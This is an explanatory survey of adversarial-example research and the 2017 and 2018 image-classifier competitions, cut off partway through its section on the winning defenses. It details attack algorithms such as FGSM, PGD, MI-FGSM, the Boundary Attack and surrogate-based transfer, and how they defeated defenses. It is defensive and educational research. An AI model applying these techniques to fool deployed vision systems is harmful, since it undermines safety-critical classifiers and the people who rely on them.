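# Adversarial image competitions from 2018 to 2021: the Adversarial Vision Challenge, GeekPwn and the Alibaba and CVPR contests

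## How image classifiers are attacked and what the 2017 contest showed

Adversarial image competitions are public contests in which some entrants alter pictures so that an image-recognition system mislabels them, while others build systems to withstand such pictures. Several took place between 2018 and 2021: one at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, others at the GeekPwn events in China, a series run by Alibaba, and two with a 2021 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Their rules use terms and methods from the research of the preceding years. The competitions followed a 2017 contest organized by Google Brain, a Google research group.

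An image classifier reads a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. It computes a score for every label on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring label. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original content. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, gave to a photograph. They altered each value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

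Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. No input has moved by more than ε, but a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs, so the shifts add up. Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

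### Budgets, goals and access

Contest rules need to limit how far a picture may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. In a 64 × 64 colour picture, which has 12,288 values on a scale of 0 to 255, changing every value by 8 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8 and an ℓ2 distance of about 887. Changing only one value by 100 gives a distance of 100 on both measures, so it is the larger change by ℓ∞ but the smaller by ℓ2. Researchers usually write ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of the full scale, such as 8/255.

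An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label. A targeted attack seeks a particular one, which is harder.

How much the attacker can find out about the model matters at least as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's internals, including its gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the model's error. In a decision-based attack, such as the Boundary Attack of 2018, the attacker can send pictures to the model but gets back only the final label. A transfer attack needs no contact with the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on their own surrogate model and hopes that they also fool the target, which they often do because models trained on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between classes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) put the share of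 examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

### Three ways to compute an attack

All three standard methods start from the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for picture x moves away from the true label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size:

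x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Only the sign of each gradient entry counts, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here Π clips the result back into the budget. PGD usually begins from a random point within the budget; without the random start it is the older iterative FGSM. The momentum method (MI-FGSM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

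gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The division scales each gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and α is ε divided by the number of steps.

Three invented pixel values show the difference. Let ε = 8, α = 2 and μ = 1, and leave out the random start.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
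| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| First gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| After FGSM (one step of 8) | 128 | 56 | 208 |
| After the first step of 2 (PGD or MI-FGSM) | 122 | 62 | 202 |
| Second gradient | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| After the second PGD step | 124 | 60 | 200 |
| After the second MI-FGSM step | 124 | 60 | 204 |

On the third pixel the gradient has changed sign, so PGD moves the pixel back to its starting value. The momentum sum in MI-FGSM is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is still positive, so MI-FGSM keeps moving the pixel in the same direction.

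Momentum helps attacks transfer to networks they were not computed on. Dong and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. On Inception v3 itself, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and both iterative methods succeeded on all of them. On Inception v4, which was not used to compute the attacks, FGSM succeeded on 28.2%, plain iteration on only 22.8%, and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. They interpreted this as overfitting, in which plain iteration exploits weaknesses specific to the surrogate (the network used to compute the attack), while momentum avoids some of them. Attacking several surrogates at once helped more. When they averaged the raw class scores (logits) of three networks, MI-FGSM fooled a fourth, held-out network on up to 87.9% of images. Researchers still build on the method. *Optimizing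 the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive scaling to MI-FGSM and reports higher average success than the plain version.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most durable defense is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

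min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the allowed set S that makes the loss L largest for the current model parameters θ. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts θ to reduce the average (E) of that worst-case loss over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the model on the perturbed images. Later variants such as TRADES change the loss.

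Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Under seven-step PGD, it was 50.0% with white-box access, but 86.0% when the attacker ran the attack on an ordinarily trained copy of the network and transferred the resulting images. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to.

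Some defenses look strong because of gradient masking, a defect that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Masking can arise by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose class scores were so large that the probability of the correct label rounded to 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounded to zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions. Transfer attacks also get around masking because they take their gradients from another model.

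### The 2017 contest and its denoiser

The 2017 contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images and then ran every defense on every altered image. For each batch of 100 images, they chose the maximum change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ limit) at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defense on an image, and a defense scored a point for each image it labelled correctly.

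Attacks in the 2017 contest could not query the defenses, so they had to rely on adversarial images transferring from other models. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their report on the 2018 successor, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) note that this made defending much easier than it is against attacks built for a particular model.

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong, won all three tracks. Its untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM on eight surrogate models at once and fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline. Its targeted entry produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time.

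TsAIL's defense was the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a second network placed in front of an ordinary classifier. It estimates the adversarial noise in a picture and subtracts it. The team trained it on 20,000 ImageNet pictures that they had attacked with FGSM and its iterative version. They trained it to reduce the difference between what the classifier computed in one of its last layers from the cleaned picture and from the original, rather than the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures.

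HGD classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly, averaged over all the attacks in the pool, including weak ones. Kurakin and colleagues also published each defense's accuracy against the single attack that was most effective against it, which was 11.8% for HGD. The next three entries in the ranking all did better on this measure, and the entry in 24th place had the best score, 53.6%. Worst-case accuracy did not decide the prizes, though it seems more useful than the average because a real attacker would presumably pick the attack that works.

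Athalye and Carlini (2018) then attacked HGD with white-box access in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran standard PGD through it. At ε = 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Standard PGD was enough because HGD is differentiable and contains no randomness.

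In fairness to TsAIL, the contest never allowed white-box access (access to a model's internals), and Kurakin and colleagues still considered denoising effective against attackers without it. But the HGD paper had also claimed white-box robustness, and its tests assumed the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a denoiser might be present. They add that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too, and HGD's 11.8% fits that pattern.

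### How researchers test defenses now

Researchers concluded that each defense should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defense. Two techniques are common in such attacks. If a defense contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

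In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they had selected from leading conferences. Almost all of the papers presenting these defenses had included adaptive tests, but the group generally succeeded with simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without rethinking it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

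An automatic test can still catch a lot. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, requires no tuning:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving when too few steps raise the loss;
- the same algorithm aimed at nine target labels in turn, with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the class scores (which deals with the masking described above);
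- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks together on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed the set as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim that it was conclusive.

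AutoAttack is also the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) created partly because the 2017 and 2018 contests had closing dates and could rank only the defenses that existed at the time. RobustBench uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and if a better attack lowers a model's accuracy, it lists the lower figure. It excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimization loop for each input, because no standard test handles them reliably. HGD would meet all three conditions, and Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to zero at the same ImageNet budget.

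In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry under the ℓ∞ budget had 66.56% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models across four of the leaderboard's tracks. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track had 98 of them, none newer than 2024. The best model on that track now reaches 75.28%. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. Under AutoAttack it still mislabels roughly one test picture in four, including those it gets wrong without an attack.

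## The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: rules and winning attacks

The Adversarial Vision Challenge ran from July to November 2018 as part of that year's NeurIPS competitions. Its predecessor, the 2017 contest, gave attackers no access to the defenses. The 2018 challenge allowed decision-based attacks, in which attackers could query each model but saw only its labels. A group at the University of Tübingen organized the contest with colleagues from Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL in Lausanne.

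In their contest proposal, Brendel and colleagues wanted attacks that work from labels alone, known as decision-based attacks. Deployed systems such as autonomous cars do not reveal gradients or confidence values, and a defender can disarm most attacks that need them by masking the gradients or adding noise. Transfer attacks need neither, but the organizers thought defenders could stop those too. They wrote that defenders had done so in 2017 with ensemble adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples computed on several other networks. They expected decision-based attacks to be much harder to stop.

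### Rules

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet with 100,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. Entrants would have needed too much computing power for full ImageNet, and the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so small that people often struggle to recognize them. The organizers collected new pictures for the tests and kept them secret.

The challenge had separate tracks for robust models, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. An attack had to find the smallest change to each image, measured by ℓ2 distance, that fooled the model. The rules set no perturbation budget in any track, but they limited an attack to 1,000 queries to a model per image.

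Models had to answer each query within 40 milliseconds on a K80, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centers. They also had to be deterministic, always giving the same picture the same label, which excluded defenses that apply a new random transformation to every input. Models had to be stateless, with no memory of earlier queries. Otherwise a model could have stored the clean picture at the start of an attack, recognized later queries as altered copies of it, and repeated its first answer.

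If a model returned an error on a legitimate picture, the organizers counted the picture as adversarial. If an attack failed, they recorded a uniform grey picture as the result, which differs greatly from almost any photograph.

Every entrant received a starter kit with three trained models. The first was an ordinary ResNet-18 (ResNets are a family of image classifiers, and the number is the layer count). The second was a ResNet-50 that the organizers had adversarially trained, using a variant called adversarial logit pairing. The third was a ResNet-18 with built-in noise, frozen to keep it deterministic. The kit also held baseline attacks, including a shortened Boundary Attack and two transfer attacks that used the ResNet-50 as their surrogate. Several of the winners also used the ResNet-50 as a surrogate.

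### Scores

Write d(a, s, m) for the ℓ2 distance between a picture s and the altered version of it that attack a found against model m. The two scores were:

ModelScore(m) = median over s of [ min over a in A₅ of d(a, s, m) ]

AttackScore(a) = median over all s and all m in M₅ of d(a, s, m)

A₅ is the set of the five best untargeted attacks, and M₅ is the set of the five best models. Good models have high scores, because even the best attack on each picture needs a large change, while good attacks have low scores.

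An invented contest with two models, two attacks and three pictures shows how this works. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing every value in a 64 × 64 picture by 8/255 gives a distance of about 3.5.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, attack A | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Model M, attack B | 5 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Model M, smaller of the two | 2 | 4 | 9 | **4** |
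| Model N, attack A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Model N, attack B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Model N, smaller of the two | 1 | 3 | 5 | **3** |

Model M scores 4 and model N scores 3, so M wins. M's score is lower than its median against either attack alone, because A does better on picture 1 and B does better on picture 2. An attack's score is the median of its distances across both models. Attack A's distances are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, with a median of 4.5. Attack B's are 2, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 12, with a median of 5, so A wins.

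Taking the minimum for each picture was a clear improvement on the averages that had decided the 2017 contest. But the median doesn't reflect how large the distances above it are, so model M would still score 4 if both attacks had needed a distance of 90 on its third picture. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*, the contest's web page for defenders, a picture that the model mislabels before any attack counts as a distance of zero. A model that mislabels more than half of the unaltered pictures therefore scores zero, however well it resists attacks on the rest.

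Both scores depend on which entries are in the top five, and the top five depend on the scores. Testing every attack against every model would have avoided this circularity, but it would have taken too much computing time. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 pictures and 1,000 queries per picture, the organizers would have had to process 2 × 10⁹ queries. At 40 milliseconds per query, that would take up to 925 days on one GPU.

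The organizers ran elimination rounds instead. In the first round, they ran every attack against every model on only ten pictures, and the better half of the entries advanced. The next round used twenty pictures and again halved the field, and so on until ten models and ten attacks remained. These were run against each other on the full set of 200 pictures to determine the top five. Brendel and colleagues estimate that this procedure took at most 82 GPU-days. The organizers ran it twice during the contest and once more at the end, when the last stage used 500 secret pictures. They acknowledge that ten pictures give only a very rough estimate, so luck probably decided whether some middling entries advanced, though a really strong entry would have had to be unlucky to land in the bottom half.

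The organizers received well over three thousand submissions, from 352 participants in the robust-model track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted track. The proposal had predicted more entrants than in 2017, when 187 people entered the defense track, 153 the untargeted track and 107 the targeted track. By these counts, only the defense track grew. They may not be strictly comparable, since one participant on the contest platform may have represented a whole team.

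### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack was the obvious starting point for a label-only contest. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* as the first label-only attack to work on large image classifiers, and all three later helped to organize the challenge. The attack starts from a picture that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary between classes, whereas most attacks start from the original and add noise until the label changes.

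1. Find a starting point. For an untargeted attack, draw random pixel values until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the model puts in the target class.
2. Take a sideways step. Draw a random direction, scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and project the result so that the distance stays the same.
3. Query the model. If it now gives the correct label, drop the step and draw another.
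4. Take a step inwards, reducing the distance to the original by a small fraction ε, and query again. Keep the new picture only if the model still mislabels it.
5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat from step 2.

(The ε in step 4 is a step length and has nothing to do with a perturbation budget.)

Suppose the current distance is 10, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. The sideways step then has length 1 and leaves the distance at 10, and a successful inward step reduces it to 9.9. The walk needs sideways steps because moving straight inward soon reaches the boundary, and moving along the boundary can lead to a place where there is room to go further in.

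Step 5 adjusts δ according to how many random sideways steps stay on the wrong side of the boundary. About half should if the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step. The attack shortens δ when far fewer do, because the step is too long for the local curvature, and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts ε in the same way, using the success rate of the inward steps, and has converged when ε shrinks to zero.

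The Boundary Attack finds very small perturbations. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its median squared distance per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Two white-box attacks reached 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ (DeepFool, which treats the model as linear at each step) and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ (Carlini–Wagner). Masking gradients does not stop the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues tested it on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs and, as a side effect, pushes the gradients to zero. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded on a distilled CIFAR-10 network, with a median squared distance about 2.3 times as large as on the ordinary one.

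The Boundary Attack's drawback is that it needed about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge on the ResNet-50. DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. The contest allowed 1,000 queries, less than a thousandth of the Boundary Attack's total. Brunner and Diehl, who entered the targeted track as ttbrunner, ran their version of the attack without any additions against the five leading models. After 1,000 queries the median ℓ2 distance was 20.2, about the same as changing every pixel value by 46 out of 255, and the starting picture was still easy to see. Success in the contest therefore depended largely on how entrants used a small number of queries.

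### The two first places

A team called JeromeR (Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, of the ÉTS engineering school in Montreal) won the untargeted track. They computed directions on surrogate models and used queries to find how far to go along each one. They used few queries to search for directions at random.

JeromeR's entry had eleven surrogates: five ordinary networks, four that they had adversarially trained themselves and two with ensemble adversarial training. They ran two attacks on each surrogate, a one-step gradient attack and their own Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which gave 22 directions for each picture x. For each direction g, scaled to length 1, they searched for the smallest λ at which the target mislabeled x + λg. The search starts with a small λ and increases it exponentially until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. For example,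 if the label changes between λ = 2 and λ = 4, the next query tests 3. If each search took fifteen queries, the 22 searches would have used 330 of the 1,000 queries. They then refined the closest adversarial example with the Boundary Attack.

DDN is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. At each iteration, the gradient sets the perturbation's direction, and a separate rule shortens it slightly if the current picture already fools the model or lengthens it slightly if not. Earlier attacks of comparable strength had to search for a weight that balanced the size of the perturbation against the model's error, which took thousands of iterations. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), which Rony and Hafemann wrote with four colleagues, reports perturbations comparable to the best available in far fewer iterations.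 That speed made DDN practical for adversarial training, and the team entered a model trained with it in the defense track.

Rony and Hafemann attributed much of their success to their choice of surrogate models. They observed that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better. As evidence, they plotted the labels that an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 gives to images around one example. The decision boundary was much closer along the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 than along the gradient of an ordinarily trained one.

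A plot around one picture is weak evidence, but other entrants' results support the same conclusion. Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, won the targeted track and came third in the untargeted one. The team reported that the best surrogates balance accuracy on unaltered pictures against robust accuracy. It's less clear whether adversarially trained surrogates are better in general or only against targets that are also adversarially trained, as the leading models in this contest were.

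Petuum-CMU's method was the simplest of the top entries. The team trained its surrogates with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that it also used for its defense. It used a single ResNet-34 for the untargeted track and averaged the logits of a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 for the targeted track. It ran PGD, FGSM and DeepFool on the surrogate, then kept whichever result fooled the target with the smallest change. The team's published algorithm uses the target model's labels only to check which finished images fool the target.

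JeromeR's attack, by contrast, often found no adversarial image in the targeted track. It then returned a training picture of the target class, which counts as a success at a very large distance, and the entry still came third. One explanation for Petuum-CMU's better result with a method that is simpler on paper is that it attacked two surrogates jointly, while JeromeR attacked each of its eleven separately. Dong and colleagues had already found in 2017 that joint attacks transfer better. Petuum-CMU may also have had an advantage because the final scoring ran each attack against the top five models, which included its own defense, and its surrogates came from the same training method as that defense. JeromeR had a similar advantage, since its defense came third.

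### Random searches with better aim

The teams in second place stayed closer to the Boundary Attack. They kept the random walk and changed where the random steps come from.

Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, who entered as csy530216, came second in the untargeted track with an evolutionary search. A 64 × 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, which is a lot to explore in 1,000 queries, so the team drew noise for only 300 values, a grid of 10 × 10 points in three colours. They enlarged this noise smoothly to 40 × 40 pixels and added it to the middle of the picture, leaving the border unchanged. They assumed that smooth noise works better than grainy noise and that changes to the main object, usually near the centre, matter more.

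Each round of the search then has one query. The attack moves the current picture a fraction μ of the way towards the original, adds the enlarged noise and rescales the result so that the noise does not undo the gain in distance. If the target still mislabels the new picture, the attack keeps it. It sets μ by an old rule of thumb from evolutionary computing:

μ ← μ · exp(P − 1/5)

P is the share of recent trials that succeeded. The attack takes longer steps towards the original when P is above one fifth and shorter steps when it is below.

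The attack also learns which of the 300 values are worth changing. It gives each value i its own variance cᵢ, and after every success it updates a running record p of the noise z that worked:

p ← 0.99 · p + √(0.01 · 1.99) · z/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999 · cᵢ + 0.001 · pᵢ²

Here σ is the scale of the noise. Values whose changes have led to success get a larger variance, so the attack changes them more in later rounds. This is a simplified form of covariance matrix adaptation, a standard method for optimizing a function without gradients.

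It can't have contributed much within the contest's limits. With 1,000 queries and a success rate near one in five, the attack would make about 200 updates. The starting value would still have about 82% of the weight in each variance, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested a close relative of this attack in more detail. They also proved why such a search needs the pull towards the original. If the noise has no preferred direction, the chance that a random step brings the picture closer to the original shrinks with the square of the number of values. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every random step is nearly perpendicular to the direction towards the original.

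Their results on SphereFace, a face-recognition model, show where the gains came from. These are mean squared errors for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries, and smaller is better:

| Attack | Error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 7.0 |
| Evolutionary search, fixed variances | 2.6 |
| With adapted variances | 2.4 |
| Also changing only a few promising values at a time | 1.7 |
| Full attack, with noise drawn on a smaller grid | 0.34 |

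Adapting the variances helped a little, and drawing the noise on a smaller grid cut the error by a factor of five. The evolutionary attack suited the contest's limit of 1,000 queries because its advantage over the Boundary Attack was larger with fewer queries. Its error was about a fourteenth of the Boundary Attack's after 1,000 queries and about two-thirds after 100,000.

Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, took second place in the targeted track with their entry, ttbrunner. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes their method as the Boundary Attack with biased sampling, which uses prior knowledge about adversarial examples to make some random directions more likely than others.

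Their first bias was towards smooth patterns. Many of the best defenses in 2017 removed noise or randomly transformed the picture, and both mainly destroy fine-grained changes. So Brunner and Diehl replaced independent noise on each pixel with Perlin noise, which computer-graphics artists use to make natural-looking textures such as clouds. They tested the idea with a very simple attack that adds random noise of a given size to the original, checks the label, and reduces the size whenever it finds an adversarial example. Its median distance in the untargeted track was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, which was enough to put what they had intended as a dummy entry in the top ten.

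The other bias came from surrogates. At each step the attack computes a gradient on a surrogate and projects it onto the plane of possible sideways steps. It then mixes the projected gradient g with the random direction r:

step = (1 − w) · r + w · g

With w = 0 this is the ordinary random step, and with w = 1 it amounts to a step of PGD on the surrogate. Brunner and Diehl used w = 0.5. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong, the attack can still make progress through the random part of the step, so a poor surrogate only slows it down, whereas a plain transfer attack would fail.

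They also changed the rule for step sizes. With so few queries, success rates are too noisy to guide them, so their version shortens both steps after each failure and restores them to full length after a success.

Against the top five models, Perlin noise reduced the median targeted distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and surrogate gradients reduced it further to 9.5. The surrogates were the ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the starter kit. In a separate test on ImageNet, Brunner and colleagues used an ordinary network as the surrogate, and the gradients helped much less. Adding them to Perlin noise raised the success rate after 15,000 queries from 57% to 60%. They suggest the adversarially trained ResNet-50 may explain the difference, which fits what JeromeR and Petuum-CMU had found.

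### Curls and Whey

Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang of Tianjin University entered as Degurechaff and came fourth in both attack tracks. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) describes a two-part method that grew out of this work.

Curls computes the path on the surrogate. Iterative attacks normally raise the surrogate's loss at every step. Shi and colleagues noticed that a path that first lowers the loss and then raises it sometimes crosses the target's boundary closer to the original image. Their attack runs both kinds of path and keeps the better result. A binary search between that result and the original then shortens the perturbation.

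Whey removes noise that isn't needed to fool the target model. It groups the changed values by the size of the change, then halves the changes in one group at a time, undoing any cut that stops the model from mislabeling the picture. It then repeatedly sets a random 1% of the changes to zero, undoing failed cuts in the same way.

In tests on Tiny ImageNet, the method used 200 queries per picture, 80 of them for Whey. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, the median distance was 1.33 for ordinary iterative FGSM and 1.31 for Curls without any refinement. Binary search lowered this to 1.11, and the two stages of Whey lowered it to 0.84. Nearly all of the improvement in this pairing therefore came from using the target model's outputs to trim the perturbation rather than from the new kind of path.

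For targeted attacks, Shi and colleagues blend the original image with a picture of the target class and compute the first gradient from the blend. Without this step, iterative attacks computed on ordinary surrogate models almost never reached the target class while staying close to the original image.

The team could not have entered the attack exactly as published, because that version uses the target model's loss to decide when to switch from descent to ascent. Computing the loss requires confidence scores, and the contest provided only labels. Whey and the binary search need only labels, so they would have worked under the contest's rules.

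### How strong the winning attacks were

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues tested the three winning defenses and two of the starter models against three groups of attacks: the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five winning untargeted attacks, and four gradient-based attacks with full white-box access. With 1,000 queries per picture, the winning attacks came much closer than the baselines to the strength of the white-box attacks. The organizers concluded that owners of deployed systems should not feel safe from adversarial examples just because they hide the model's internals or limit the number of queries.

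For three example pictures, Brendel and colleagues show the smallest untargeted perturbation that any winning attack found. Against the winning defenses, the changes to a lighthouse and a bus are easy to see, though nobody would mistake either object for something else. The change to a parking meter is hard to spot. Targeted perturbations were much larger, and some contained recognizable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

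### Was this a victory for decision-based attacks?

The organizers' report describes the winning entries in the untargeted track as decision-based attacks and credits them with making such attacks far more efficient, though the term "decision-based" fits some of the entries better than others.

| Team | Untargeted | Targeted | Source of the directions | Use of the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
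| JeromeR | 1st | 3rd | Eleven surrogates | Finding the boundary along each direction, then refining |
| Petuum-CMU | 3rd | 1st | One or two robust surrogates | Checking finished pictures |
| csy530216 | 2nd | | Random search from a transferred starting point | Accepting or rejecting every step |
| ttbrunner | | 2nd | Random search biased towards surrogate gradients | Accepting or rejecting every step |

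The disagreement is partly about definitions. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) counts transfer attacks as one kind of decision-based attack, which makes every entry decision-based. But the paper that introduced the Boundary Attack treated the two as separate categories and listed not needing a surrogate model as a main advantage of decision-based attacks. By that standard, transfer attacks took both first places, and none of the teams in the table used a purely decision-based attack. Even csy530216 found its starting point by attacking the starter kit's ResNet-50 and transferring the result. Brunner and colleagues, who had corresponded with other teams, write that most of the winning attackers used variants of PGD transfer attacks with large adversarially trained ensembles.

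Transfer attacks came first in both tracks, even though most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training, according to Brunner and colleagues. The proposal had argued that defenders could stop transfer attacks with this defense.

Labels from the target model still made transfer attacks much more effective. JeromeR could try 22 directions on the target, measure how far each had to go and keep the best. A direction that would have failed at a fixed budget could succeed at a slightly longer distance, and one that would have succeeded easily could be shortened. Shi and colleagues' figures suggest how much this shortening helps. I expect a 2017-style entry with no queries would have done badly under the 2018 scoring, though nobody seems to have run that comparison.

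The contest's conditions also favored surrogates. Entrants had the same training data as the defenders, an adversarially trained model to start from, and a query limit far too low for an unaided random search. Attackers of commercial systems often lack the training data. With a weaker surrogate and more queries, the Boundary Attack can overtake a transfer attack. In Brunner and colleagues' targeted test on ImageNet, a PGD transfer attack from an ordinary network succeeded on 7% of pictures after 500 queries, compared with 1% for the Boundary Attack. After 15,000 queries, the transfer attack had reached 9% and the Boundary Attack 33%. The biased Boundary Attack, which combined the same weak surrogate with smooth noise and a mask that concentrates changes where the two pictures differ most, reached 85%.

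## The winning defenses of the Adversarial Vision Challenge and how they fared later

The three best defenses in the 2018 challenge all used adversarial training, and each team changed a different part of it. Petuum-CMU, which came first, changed the loss that the network minimizes. Wilson, a team from Tsinghua University, came second by adding training examples computed on other networks. JeromeR came third with a different attack for generating the training examples.

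Petuum-CMU entered a method it called TRADES. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues set out the theory behind it and tested it on other datasets. Three of the paper's six authors were on the contest team.

### Natural error and robust error

The natural error of a model is the share of unaltered pictures that it mislabels. Its robust error is the share of pictures for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. A perturbation of zero is also within the budget, so the robust error can never be lower than the natural error. (The team's account in the organizers' report prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

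The difference between them is the boundary error, which is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

If a model mislabels 10 of 100 unaltered pictures, and an attacker can make it mislabel 25 others within the budget, its natural error is 10% and its boundary error is 25%. Its robust error is the sum of the two, 35%, so its robust accuracy is 65%.

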